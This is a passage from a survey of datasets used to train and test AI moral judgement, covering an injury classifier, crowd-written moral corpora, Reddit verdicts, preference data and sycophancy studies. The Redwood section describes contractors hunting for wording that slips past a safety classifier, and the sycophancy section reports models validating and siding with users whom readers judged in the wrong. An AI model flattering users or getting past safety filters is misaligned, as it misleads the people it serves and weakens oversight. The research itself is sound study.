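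The narrow question produced very consistent labels. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39 per cent of a test set of 100,033 passages. Because only 2.4 per cent of the passages were injurious, the labellers would agree on most of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this, and it is roughly 0.92 if both labellers used the label at about that rate, compared with 0.54 for the values in *Goofus & Gallant*.

Ziegler and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier that filters the language model's output. The classifier rejects any sentence with a score above about 0.2 per cent, and so discards about a quarter of the harmless ones. People judged the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones, and the filter missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

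The researchers also wanted the classifier to withstand people trying to fool it. Contractors looked for descriptions of injuries that it missed, and the researchers added these to the training data. Using a tool that suggested changes of wording, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a miss with the original classifier and 26 minutes with the final one.

Many of the misses depended on context. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character insists that he is fine although a friend tells him to look at his hand. The friend's last line, "It's your only one!", contains no word that describes an injury. Labellers disagreed more often on passages written to fool the classifier, about 10 per cent of the time.

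The labels record whether someone is injured, not whether anyone acted wrongly. Under the written definition, a surgeon's incision would seem to count as an injury, but a successful fraud would not. Redwood also used the labels to train only the filter, so the language model kept generating injuries as before. Redwood chose the task because it was simple enough to test how reliable a classifier could become. Annotators agreed closely about injuries, but they might agree less about right and wrong in the same stories.

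### Labels written by a language model

Trained students took six months to label 25 games. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covered 134 by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write the labels. The resulting collection, MACHIAVELLI, consists of choose-your-own-adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next from a list. It contains more than half a million scenes, labelled for ethical violations, harm to people's wellbeing and attempts to gain power.

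The researchers found that the model labelled the text better than the human annotators did, as measured against a set of correct answers that also depended on somebody's judgement. Still, the result made it practical to label long interactive stories in far more detail than a team of students could manage.

Pan and colleagues used their labels mainly to score agents, as in Jiminy Cricket. They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, which they reduced by using language models to steer the agents. Neither project trained a chatbot on its labelled stories, so neither shows how such training would change a chatbot's behaviour.

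### Reading dark stories in the prompt

If fiction without labels did harm, developers would have a reason to filter it or add labels before training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) come close to testing whether it does in *Bad company corrupts good morals*. They collected 300 negative narratives, of which 100 were first-person accounts of killings adapted from real criminal cases and 200 described everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. They put narratives in a model's prompt and then gave it the Moral Scenarios questions from MMLU, a widely used test. For each question, the model reads two short situations and chooses which of them, if either, involves clear wrongdoing.

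They report average falls in accuracy of 12 to 31 per cent, although some models barely changed. After the accounts of killings, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60 to 49 per cent and Mistral-7B from 53 to 39. But according to Yu and colleagues, the GPT models became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Mistral-7B began to condemn harmless acts. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean that a model has picked up a story's morals.

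The paper also describes no control in which the models read neutral text of the same length. A long, irrelevant passage might lower accuracy whatever its content. Some results suggest that content matters, since first-person accounts lowered accuracy more than third-person versions of the same events, and stories about mistreating vulnerable people lowered it most on questions about vulnerable people. But these results don't show how much of the drop neutral text would have caused.

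The study put the narratives in the prompt and didn't train the models on them, so the effect would be gone in a new conversation. A model that trains on a crime novel also trains on a vast amount of other text and then goes through post-training, which may weaken or remove the novel's influence. The study gives developers a reason to test dark fiction as training data, but it doesn't show what the result would be. Finding out would take the kind of training comparison that Tice and colleagues made with documents about AI systems, which is also needed for fables.

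### Permission to use the books

Modern fiction is usually under copyright. Ziegler and colleagues took their stories from an archive of a fan-fiction site and marked the question about consent as not applicable on a checklist for authors. Copyright owners have since brought dozens of cases over AI, Reuters reports in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Harfield (2026) counts eight new cases in November 2026 in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

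Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, based partly on the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had not broken the law by training on copyrighted books, but that it had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic settled, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment is for using pirated copies, so it doesn't establish that developers must pay to train on books they have bought.

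Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts. *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), from EconoTimes, points out that his decision and one from the same month in a case against Meta each depended on its own facts.

On 29 September 2026, in the first ruling from an appeals court, the Third Circuit rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, an AI start-up that had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing product. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, presents the ruling as a warning to companies that make chatbots. But the judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. A chatbot trained on a novel doesn't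 replace that novel as directly as one legal search tool replaces another.

Judge Sidney Stein in New York may issue a decision that bears more closely on novels. He is hearing combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue that this is unlicensed copying for products that compete with theirs, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The US government has filed a brief supporting fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Both sides had finished their written arguments about the books by 24 November, but the court had yet to schedule a hearing, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), from the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs.

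Researchers who want others to check their labels usually publish the labelled passages too. Even a clear win for OpenAI might not cover this, because reprinting parts of a novel is a different use from training on it. Books old enough to be out of copyright avoid the problem, but they reflect their authors' older views of good conduct.

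## Situations and rules written by crowd workers

A developer who pays people to write new situations doesn't need permission to use a novelist's work, and can decide in advance what each example should show. Researchers usually find these writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and built the main collections between 2020 and 2023.

### How researchers make a crowd-written corpus

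A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for research. The steps below follow an invented situation through the usual process. The real projects differed in which steps they used and in what order.

1. The researchers look for a seed, a situation to start from, perhaps on a forum or in an advice column. Here it is "finding the answers to tomorrow's exam on the library printer".
2. They write instructions with worked examples and test applicants on them.
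3. One worker writes a rule: "You shouldn't use exam answers that you find by accident." Another writes three things that a student called Priya might do. She could hand the pages to the exams office, photograph them, or leave them on the printer.
4. Five other workers judge each action without seeing the writer's opinion. All five accept handing the pages in, and all five reject photographing them. Three accept leaving them on the printer and two object.
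5. The researchers keep the actions that enough workers agree on. If they require four votes out of five, they discard the one about leaving the pages on the printer.

The discarded action is the one on which a student might most want advice.

### Rules about other people's situations

For Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly), the *Dear Abby* advice column and ROCStories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, nearly three for each.

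Workers also label the rules with 12 kinds of attributes, including whether the conduct is good or bad, whether it is legal, how strongly the surrounding culture pushes people towards or away from it, and which moral foundation the rule appeals to. Moral foundations are basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, that one psychological theory uses to classify moral judgements. A worker might mark using the exam answers as bad, probably legal, strongly discouraged and a matter of fairness, most of which a single label of "unacceptable" would not record.

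Few of the rules were annotated by more than one worker. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports 365,000 attribute sets. If every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters have only one, and for those rules a developer can't check whether another worker would have agreed. The main exception is a group of 400 rules, 100 from each source, each annotated by 50 people.

### Two ways to reach the same goal

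*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) turns rules of thumb from Social Chemistry into stories that show a character both following and breaking them. The researchers had 130 workers, nearly all in the United States, write the stories. They left out controversial and neutral rules, then offered each worker three to choose from. Every story has seven sentences: the norm, the situation, the character's goal, an action that respects the norm, its consequence, an action that breaks the norm, and its consequence.

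In one story, the norm is that damaging other people's property is illegal. Kim wants to retrieve a baseball that he and his sister hit into a neighbour's yard. In the good version, he leaves a note on the neighbour's door, and the neighbour returns the ball. In the bad version, he cuts a hole in the fence, and the neighbour catches him. Kim has the same goal in both versions and changes only his method. This makes the story suitable for training an assistant, which has to finish tasks as well as behave properly.

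Workers had to pass a qualification round, and the researchers kept reviewing samples of their work. A final validation round reduced about 14,000 stories to 12,000. The researchers also told workers to avoid words such as "steal" when describing actions, because a classifier could learn to recognize the word instead of the conduct.

To see how much a classifier relied on such clues, Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining, to tell good actions from bad. They used three test sets: one with unfamiliar norms, one that avoided words that usually go with one label, and one with pairs of actions with very similar wording.

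| What RoBERTa read | Unfamiliar norms | Few telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The action and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The action, norm, situation and goal | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

RoBERTa does much better when given the norm, which suggests that it was relating the action to the rule. The last row is less encouraging because workers tended to give good deeds happy endings and bad deeds unhappy ones, so a classifier could label an action from its ending alone.

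The researchers also trained models to write the actions. Human judges found that actions written by the language model BART fitted the norm 66 per cent of the time. A longer procedure raised this to 89 per cent. The system first wrote ten actions, picked the one that a classifier rated best, and predicted its consequences. It then wrote and ranked new actions, taking the most likely consequence into account. The judges were workers who had written many of the stories, so the result shows that the system met the workers' own standard.

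### Selecting clear-cut cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS corpus, for which crowd workers invented most of the situations. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four are named after justice and three traditions in moral philosophy: deontology (which stresses duties and rules), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (wellbeing). The fifth covers everyday moral intuitions.

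| Part | What a model has to decide | Votes needed to keep an example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait | 3 of 3 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two experiences is more pleasant | A majority of 7 |
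| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong | 4 of 5 |

Workers voted only on examples they had not written. About half of the commonsense part consists of longer Reddit posts, which the researchers selected by readers' votes instead.

The writers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. They often wrote examples in closely matched groups, so that a classifier would have to detect the detail that matters. In one pair, Eric sees a man running for a lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it.

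Hendrycks and colleagues left out dilemmas on purpose. They count "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. They also told workers to avoid subjects such as capital punishment.

Four votes out of five sounds strict, but disputed cases can still get through. Suppose 70 per cent of all possible workers would call an act wrong, and five of them judge it independently. The chance that at least four call it wrong is

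5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

About half of such acts would therefore enter the corpus as clearly wrong, even though three people in ten disagree.

To check the existing labels, ten English-speaking workers in India relabelled each short commonsense example in the test set. Their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms.

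### The harder test set

ETHICS has a normal test set and a Hard Test. To choose the hard examples, the researchers trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80 per cent of the examples and had them predict the other 20 per cent. They repeated this with different splits until every example had a score. The examples with the largest average errors went into the Hard Test, so it contains few cases that a model can solve from an obvious word.

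RoBERTa-large scored 90 per cent on the normal commonsense test and 63 per cent on the hard one. The smaller BERT-base fell from 87 to 49 per cent, no better than chance. Scores on some other parts look lower still because a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. Guessing gets a group of four yes/no questions right one time in 16.

The drop suggests that the models had relied on superficial clues, but mislabelled examples could also have caused it. A model that understands a mislabelled example will appear to make a large error, so the selection method will tend to collect such examples. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a further round of label checks for the normal test set but not for the Hard Test.

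In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024), two researchers with training in philosophy relabelled 100 examples from each of the deontology, virtue and utilitarianism parts of the ETHICS dataset. They disagreed with 19 per cent of the utilitarianism labels. They also often found that context was missing, in 17 per cent of the utilitarianism examples and 8 per cent of the deontology examples. They could answer 18 per cent of the deontology examples just by knowing what is physically impossible.

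The 19 per cent needs careful interpretation, because workers had ranked the experiences as a typical American would, and a philosopher has no special authority on what a typical American finds pleasant. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin make the stronger objection that this part doesn't test utilitarianism at all. Pleasure is only one account of wellbeing, and the instructions asked how pleasant a scene was for the person in it, whereas utilitarians count everyone affected.

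A model trained on these rankings can pick up the same narrowness. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa to score scenes so that the more pleasant scene in each pair got the higher score. The model scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident involving the narrator, and winning $100,000 above winning $101,000.

### Adding conversation and context

Because one-sentence situations are not much like conversations with a chatbot, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected rules of thumb about chatbots' replies for *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They took questions from a Reddit forum and had three chatbots answer them. For each reply in the corpus, three workers from a pool of 186 each wrote a rule and judged whether the reply followed it, how many people worldwide would accept it and how serious it would be to break it.

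As in Social Chemistry, the rules can conflict. When a chatbot replied that it smoked marijuana for anxiety, it broke a rule against illegal acts but followed the rule that people should be free to use any treatment that works. Workers also wrote a new reply that followed their rule or was at least neutral. A developer can use the new reply as an example to imitate, or pair it with the original reply if the original broke the rule.

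Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) moved on to whole conversations in *ProsocialDialog*. Some conversations started from examples of bad conduct in Social Chemistry and ETHICS. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generated the troubling remarks, because writing them all day could distress the crowd workers. The workers wrote the replies, basing each on a rule of thumb.

The safety labels in ProsocialDialog specify whether a chatbot should next chat normally, respond with caution or get a human to intervene. Three workers labelled each of GPT-3's lines and gave a one-sentence reason. Where the workers disagreed about caution, the researchers recorded the disagreement by labelling the line as "possibly" or "probably" needing caution.

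For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a behaviour and a setting and asked under what conditions the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. This reverses the usual order, in which workers are given a situation and choose the label. Their answers list conditions such as a person's role, age or country, so a small change in the situation can change the label. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

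NormBank's "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what people very probably do. A developer who reads it as approval would treat common habits as obligations.

The table compares the three. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation measure agreement on roughly the same scale as kappa.

| Corpus | Size | What it added to the label | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 38,000 questions with replies, 99,000 rules | Whether a reply follows the rule, how serious a breach is, a better reply | Intraclass correlation of 0.42 to 0.72, depending on the attribute |
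| ProsocialDialog | 58,000 conversations, 160,000 rules | What the chatbot should do next, and why | Alpha of 0.49 |
| NormBank | 155,000 norms | The conditions under which the label holds | Outside raters judged about half fully correct |

### When the writer is also the judge

Having one person invent a situation and judge it is quick, because they supply the text and label together. The writer also knows the facts and motives, which a reader of a forum post would have to guess. If workers write the examples themselves rather than using a chatbot, they can make Eric's two choices at the lift differ in only one respect, which is rare in real events. Researchers can also request situations that people seldom write about.

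The drawback is that workers choose situations to fit the label. A worker who needs a clearly wrong act will choose one that other people will recognise as wrong. Those who check the example then agree, partly because the worker wrote it to get their agreement, and the researchers discard most of the cases where they don't. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese corpus with the same five kinds of example as ETHICS, also excludes examples with split votes.

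Models trained on what remains have little chance to learn to recognise disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which readers had split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one random post of each kind, BERT-large was less certain about the disputed one 58 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

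A writer's personal opinion can also pass for a general norm. One of the Moral Stories gives the norm that you should be respectful of others at work. James wants to eat at his desk in an open-plan office. The moral action is to buy a salad, and the immoral one is to buy a curry, whose smell annoys his colleagues. Few people would object to the norm, but many would disagree that buying the curry is immoral. Checking only the story's form will miss this problem.

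The Moral Integrity Corpus better separates writing rules from describing them. Workers first described the attributes of their own rules, and then three new workers described each rule without seeing the conversation. This lets researchers see where a writer's view is unusual. However, the second opinion isn't always better. Ziems and colleagues cite a NormBank worker who labelled honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year. Another annotator, who apparently didn't know the custom, labelled it unexpected.

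### Training on the corpora and testing with them

Hendrycks and colleagues meant ETHICS as a test and thought it too small to teach a model ethics, but it has still been used for training. A classifier trained on ETHICS steered the agents in the Jiminy Cricket games, and Delphi's training data included the commonsense part of ETHICS, along with Social Chemistry and Moral Stories.

ProsocialDialog provides the most direct evidence about a chatbot's behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on it and ordinary conversations, then gave it offensive comments from Reddit. The version of Prost that wrote a rule of thumb before replying disagreed with 39 per cent of the comments and agreed with 5 per cent. GPT-3, without this training, disagreed with 11 per cent and agreed with 19 per cent. However, a classifier flagged 19 per cent of the replies from the version of Prost that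 wrote rules as offensive, compared with 6 per cent from a version that didn't. Kim and colleagues think the classifier wrongly flagged replies that repeated a prejudice in order to reject it.

Training on one corpus doesn't necessarily help with another. The same researchers built a model to predict ProsocialDialog's safety labels. Its accuracy was 73.4 per cent with no earlier moral training, 73.1 per cent after training on Social Chemistry, 74.0 per cent after the Moral Integrity Corpus and 77.1 per cent after Delphi's larger mixture. Learning to write rules of thumb about everyday situations apparently did little to help the model judge whether a conversation needed caution.

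Al Nahian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that value models trained on large crowdsourced corpora had often performed disappointingly in practice. They presented the much smaller *Goofus & Gallant* corpus as a better alternative but did not test it against the larger ones.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used the older corpora as tests. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used the 400 Social Chemistry rules that have 50 annotators each, so a model's answer can be compared with a range of opinions. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested three models on 400 examples from each of Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and ETHICS.

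On Moral Stories, where a model picks the better of two actions, GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent. That leaves almost no room to measure improvement, and the stories have been online since 2020, so some of them may have been in GPT-5's training data. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9, about what guessing would give. Qwen is unlikely to be worse at judging everyday morality than RoBERTa was in 2020, so the prompt or the answer format may explain its low score.

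On Social Chemistry, Huang and colleagues asked for a rating on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". All three models scored between 50 and 57 per cent, and GPT-5 no longer had its large lead. A model must choose the same grade as the annotator to be marked correct, and most rules have only one annotator. A person who rated an act "bad" when the annotator chose "very bad" would also be marked wrong.

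## Forum posts judged by other readers

On r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict from their own lives to find out whether they behaved badly, and strangers tell them. Crowd workers, by contrast, often invent a situation to fit a label. Researchers don't have to pay for the forum's stories or judgements, and there are a lot of both. Sabri and Bsher (2023) downloaded 817,661 posts for *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning*.

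### From a post to a label

*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) reports that the forum's rules require each direct reply to a post to give a verdict and explain it. Readers vote the replies up or down, and after 18 hours the post officially receives the verdict of the highest-scoring reply. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) uses this 18-hour cut-off, while *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) gives it as 18 days, probably by mistake.

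There are four main verdicts. A fifth, INFO, asks the poster for more information, and both counts below leave it out.

| Verdict | Who is at fault | Share of 1.26 million replies (Botzer and colleagues) | Share of 270,709 posts (Sabri and Bsher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA ("not the asshole") | Someone else | 57% | 75% |
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | The poster | 30% | 18% |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | Nobody | 7% | 5% |
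| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | Everyone | 6% | 3% |

About 36 per cent of replies blame the poster, alone or with others, but only 20 per cent of official verdicts do. This is partly because each post gets a single verdict, which omits the minority view however close the split. The two collections also cover different posts. Sabri and Bsher kept only posts above a certain score, and Botzer and colleagues found that posts with favourable judgements tend to score higher, though they studied ten other Reddit forums.

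The label a post receives can depend on how a researcher derives it from the replies. Suppose Dan promised to look after his sister's dog for a weekend, then cancelled the night before because she had once done the same to him with his cat. He gets 100 replies: 40 NTA, 34 YTA, 16 ESH, 6 NAH and 4 INFO. The reply with the most votes is a joke that gives the verdict ESH. The post would be labelled NTA if the researcher used the most common verdict, but ESH if they used the top-voted reply.

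| How the researcher chooses the label | Label |
|---|---|
| Verdict of the top reply | Everyone is at fault |
| Most common verdict | Dan is not at fault |
| Two groups, YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH | Dan is at fault, by 50 to 46 |
| Full distribution | Readers are almost evenly divided |

Readers may have voted for the joke rather than the verdict. Research on the forum commonly groups the verdicts, which reverses the most common answer here because people who blamed everyone are then counted as blaming Dan. A developer would need the full distribution to see that this is a poor example of clearly good or bad conduct.

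### Scruples

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) records how many readers gave each verdict on an anecdote. It contains 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgements, though half the anecdotes have eight or fewer. A program found the verdicts by searching only the direct replies to each post.

Posters often edit their stories after reading the replies, and these edits could give away the verdict. Lourie and colleagues therefore used the original text, which a program on the forum saves in a comment. The precaution seems to matter. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues examined a sample of 5,000 posts, and 35 per cent of those containing the word "edit" had a verdict against the poster, compared with about 25 per cent overall.

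Scruples also has a simpler task called Dilemmas. The researchers took short descriptions of actions from the posts' titles, paired them at random to make 10,000 comparisons, and had at least five crowd workers choose the less ethical action in each. In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Random pairing produces plenty of comparisons, but the two actions are often unrelated, and neither may be clearly worse.

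Lourie and colleagues wanted to know how well any program could do when people disagree. They imagined one that knew exactly what share of the community would choose each verdict and always predicted the most popular. Even this program would make mistakes, because the few people who actually reply may not reflect the community. Suppose 60 per cent of readers would clear a poster, 40 per cent would blame her, and seven of them reply. The chance that most of the seven blame her is

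0.4⁷ + 7(0.6)(0.4⁶) + 21(0.6²)(0.4⁵) + 35(0.6³)(0.4⁴) ≈ 0.29

It would be zero if readers were unanimous. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the possible answers. A perfect score is 1.

| | Verdict on a whole anecdote | Worse of two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best RoBERTa model | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.71 | 0.85 |

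The estimated maximum score for anecdotes is well below 1, so readers must often disagree, although the maximum is also lower because many posts have few replies. The model did almost as well as people on pairs of actions but much worse on anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues think it had more trouble following complicated stories than making basic moral judgements.

### Why replies are easier to classify than posts

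Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues trained one BERT classifier to predict the verdict on a post and another to predict the verdict in a reply, after deleting the verdict's abbreviation. The first was right 62 per cent of the time and the second 86 per cent.

Classifying a comment is a different task from classifying a post. A comment such as "you owe her an apology" gives a verdict even without the abbreviation, so the classifier only has to recognise disapproval. With a post, it has to predict what other people will think of a story told by someone who wants their sympathy. Many posts were also too long for BERT, which read only the first 512 tokens and could miss the part where the poster admits what he did.

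The classifier's 62 per cent accuracy was lower than the roughly 75 per cent that a program would have scored by always clearing the poster. The classifier also scored 62 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of each verdict, where guessing gets 50 per cent, so it had learned a little about the verdicts.

Later projects reported higher scores. Sabri and Bsher trained BART to write a reply to a post, and its verdict matched the real one 85 per cent of the time. They cite another project that reached 88 per cent by classifying posts. But Sabri and Bsher had removed posts whose official verdict differed from either of the top two replies, which probably made the task easier. Their best result also came from data that included each post twice, with different replies, and they split the data at random, so some posts may have been in both the training and test sets.

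### Votes, posters and invented stories

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) tested whether early votes influence later ones by giving Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote at random. An upvote raised the average final score, and a downvote lowered it. If replies work the same way, a few early readers could help decide which reply becomes the official verdict. The paper also estimates that 0.25 per cent of daily visitors vote on what they view, so a verdict may reflect a small and unusual group.

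People can read earlier replies before writing their own, so counting replies instead of votes doesn't make the judgements independent. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how much other people's opinions influence these judgements. They had 2,159 people read two posts from the forum, give a verdict on each and rate their confidence. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then answered again.

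In the control group, people changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3 per cent of judgements. The figure was 10.6 per cent when people saw how certain each side was, 15.9 per cent when they saw how divided readers were, and 12.1 per cent when they saw both. Among those who saw only the division, it was 27.3 per cent for people who learned they were in the minority and 7.9 per cent for those in the majority.

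None of these people saw a new fact or argument, so earlier replies may account for part of a large majority on the forum. The experiment can't show how much, because participants saw percentages rather than comments, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many posts on which readers were closely divided. They found that when people saw both kinds of information, those whose own side was more certain still tended to weaken their opinions less, while the other side's certainty had no clear effect. Confident allies might therefore help someone keep a minority opinion, whether it is sound or mistaken.

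The poster also decides what readers know. Dan may leave out that his sister had offered to pay for a kennel, or that she cancelled on him because she was in hospital. A label may therefore fit the story as told but be wrong about what happened. Posters may get a high share of favourable verdicts because they slant their stories, or because people who have been wronged are more likely to post. The other person rarely replies, so researchers can't tell from the forum which explanation is right.

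Some posts are invented, and readers usually can't check because posters are anonymous. A made-up story can still be useful for training if its verdict is sensible. A bigger problem is that people who write for attention may choose an outrageous villain or a twist, which makes the collection less like ordinary life. Language models also make fakes easy to produce. In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had posted model-written comments under invented identities on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate.

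### Votes as preference data

Votes can also produce preference pairs. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used votes from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer by the formula

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

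An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, or 4 if the asker accepted it, and one with 31 upvotes scores 5. Scores rise with the logarithm of upvotes so that a very popular answer doesn't count hundreds of times more than a good one that few people saw. The researchers first trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answers, which helped it learn more from a smaller set of human comparisons afterwards.

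The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, has about 385,000 pairs of replies from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, law and philosophy. Early replies have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the reply with the higher score was written later. A joke can still get the higher score, and so can a reply that early voters happened to favour.

Most of these votes are about whether an answer is useful, correct or entertaining. Training on them teaches a model what forum readers like, which may include honesty and consideration, but the readers aren't directly judging anyone's conduct.

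### Testing whether models side with the user

Researchers now also use forum verdicts to test chatbots for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. If most readers think a poster was in the wrong but he wants to hear otherwise, a sycophantic model will side with him.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model checked each model's answer and the top human reply for three signs of sycophancy. The score for each sign is the model's rate minus the human rate. On average, the models validated the poster's feelings 50 percentage points more often than the human replies did, answered indirectly 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often.

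Some of this is a difference in manners. Strangers on Reddit can be harsh, and a model could comfort someone and still tell him to apologise. A model might also disagree with the forum because its moral standards differ. To distinguish different standards from sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts that the forum had judged in the poster's favour and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. They asked the models for a verdict on both versions. A model with consistent standards shouldn't clear both people, since the forum had blamed one of them.

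On average, the models cleared the poster in both versions in 48 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15 per cent, GPT-5 in 22 per cent and Llama-3-8B in 68 per cent. Tossing a coin for each version would give 25 per cent, so several models cleared both much more often than chance. However, a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score of zero. In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the work by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), Gemini blamed 47 per cent of the posters whom the forum had cleared. Its low score here may partly reflect a general tendency to blame posters.

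Rewriting a story can also change its facts. If GPT-4o gave the wrongdoer a better excuse than she had in the original, a fair reader might find neither person at fault. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test with DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, and found less sycophancy.

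Cheng and colleagues also used the forum's replies for training, together with two other sets of advice questions. They marked the less validating of two model answers as preferred where people had not validated the person asking, and the more validating one where people had. They then trained Llama-3-8B on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. On forum posts kept out of training, the trained model's validation score was −0.03, meaning it validated posters about as often as people did. The original model scored 0.58 on the full set. A similar method worked for indirectness but failed for framing, where the score was 0.35 before training and 0.41 after, and the trained model still seldom questioned the poster's account.

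Ordinary preference data, by contrast, tends to favour validation. In three existing collections, 38 per cent of the preferred answers to personal questions were validating, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones. Adding blunt but polite answers to the data could help, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but a developer would have to decide when bluntness is appropriate.

A model can do harm by siding with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases where the forum had judged against the poster. The human rate they give for comparison is zero, but only because they chose posts with that verdict, and some individual readers probably took the poster's side.

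Their experiments with 2,405 people don't depend on that comparison. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right than those given a non-sycophantic one, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic answers more, so training on users' preferences may make a model more sycophantic.

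### Consent and access

People post on the forum to get advice from strangers, and they probably don't expect researchers to copy their stories into a dataset. Nobody asked the sisters, bosses and ex-husbands they describe for permission. Scruples deliberately uses the original text of posts, so if a poster later removes a detail that could identify her sister, the dataset may still contain it.

Botzer and colleagues treated their work as research on human subjects and got approval from their university's ethics board. They also ran their classifier on ten other Reddit forums and counted how often other people had judged each user favourably or unfavourably, which is more than most posters would expect. They stress that they were not labelling anyone as a good or bad person.

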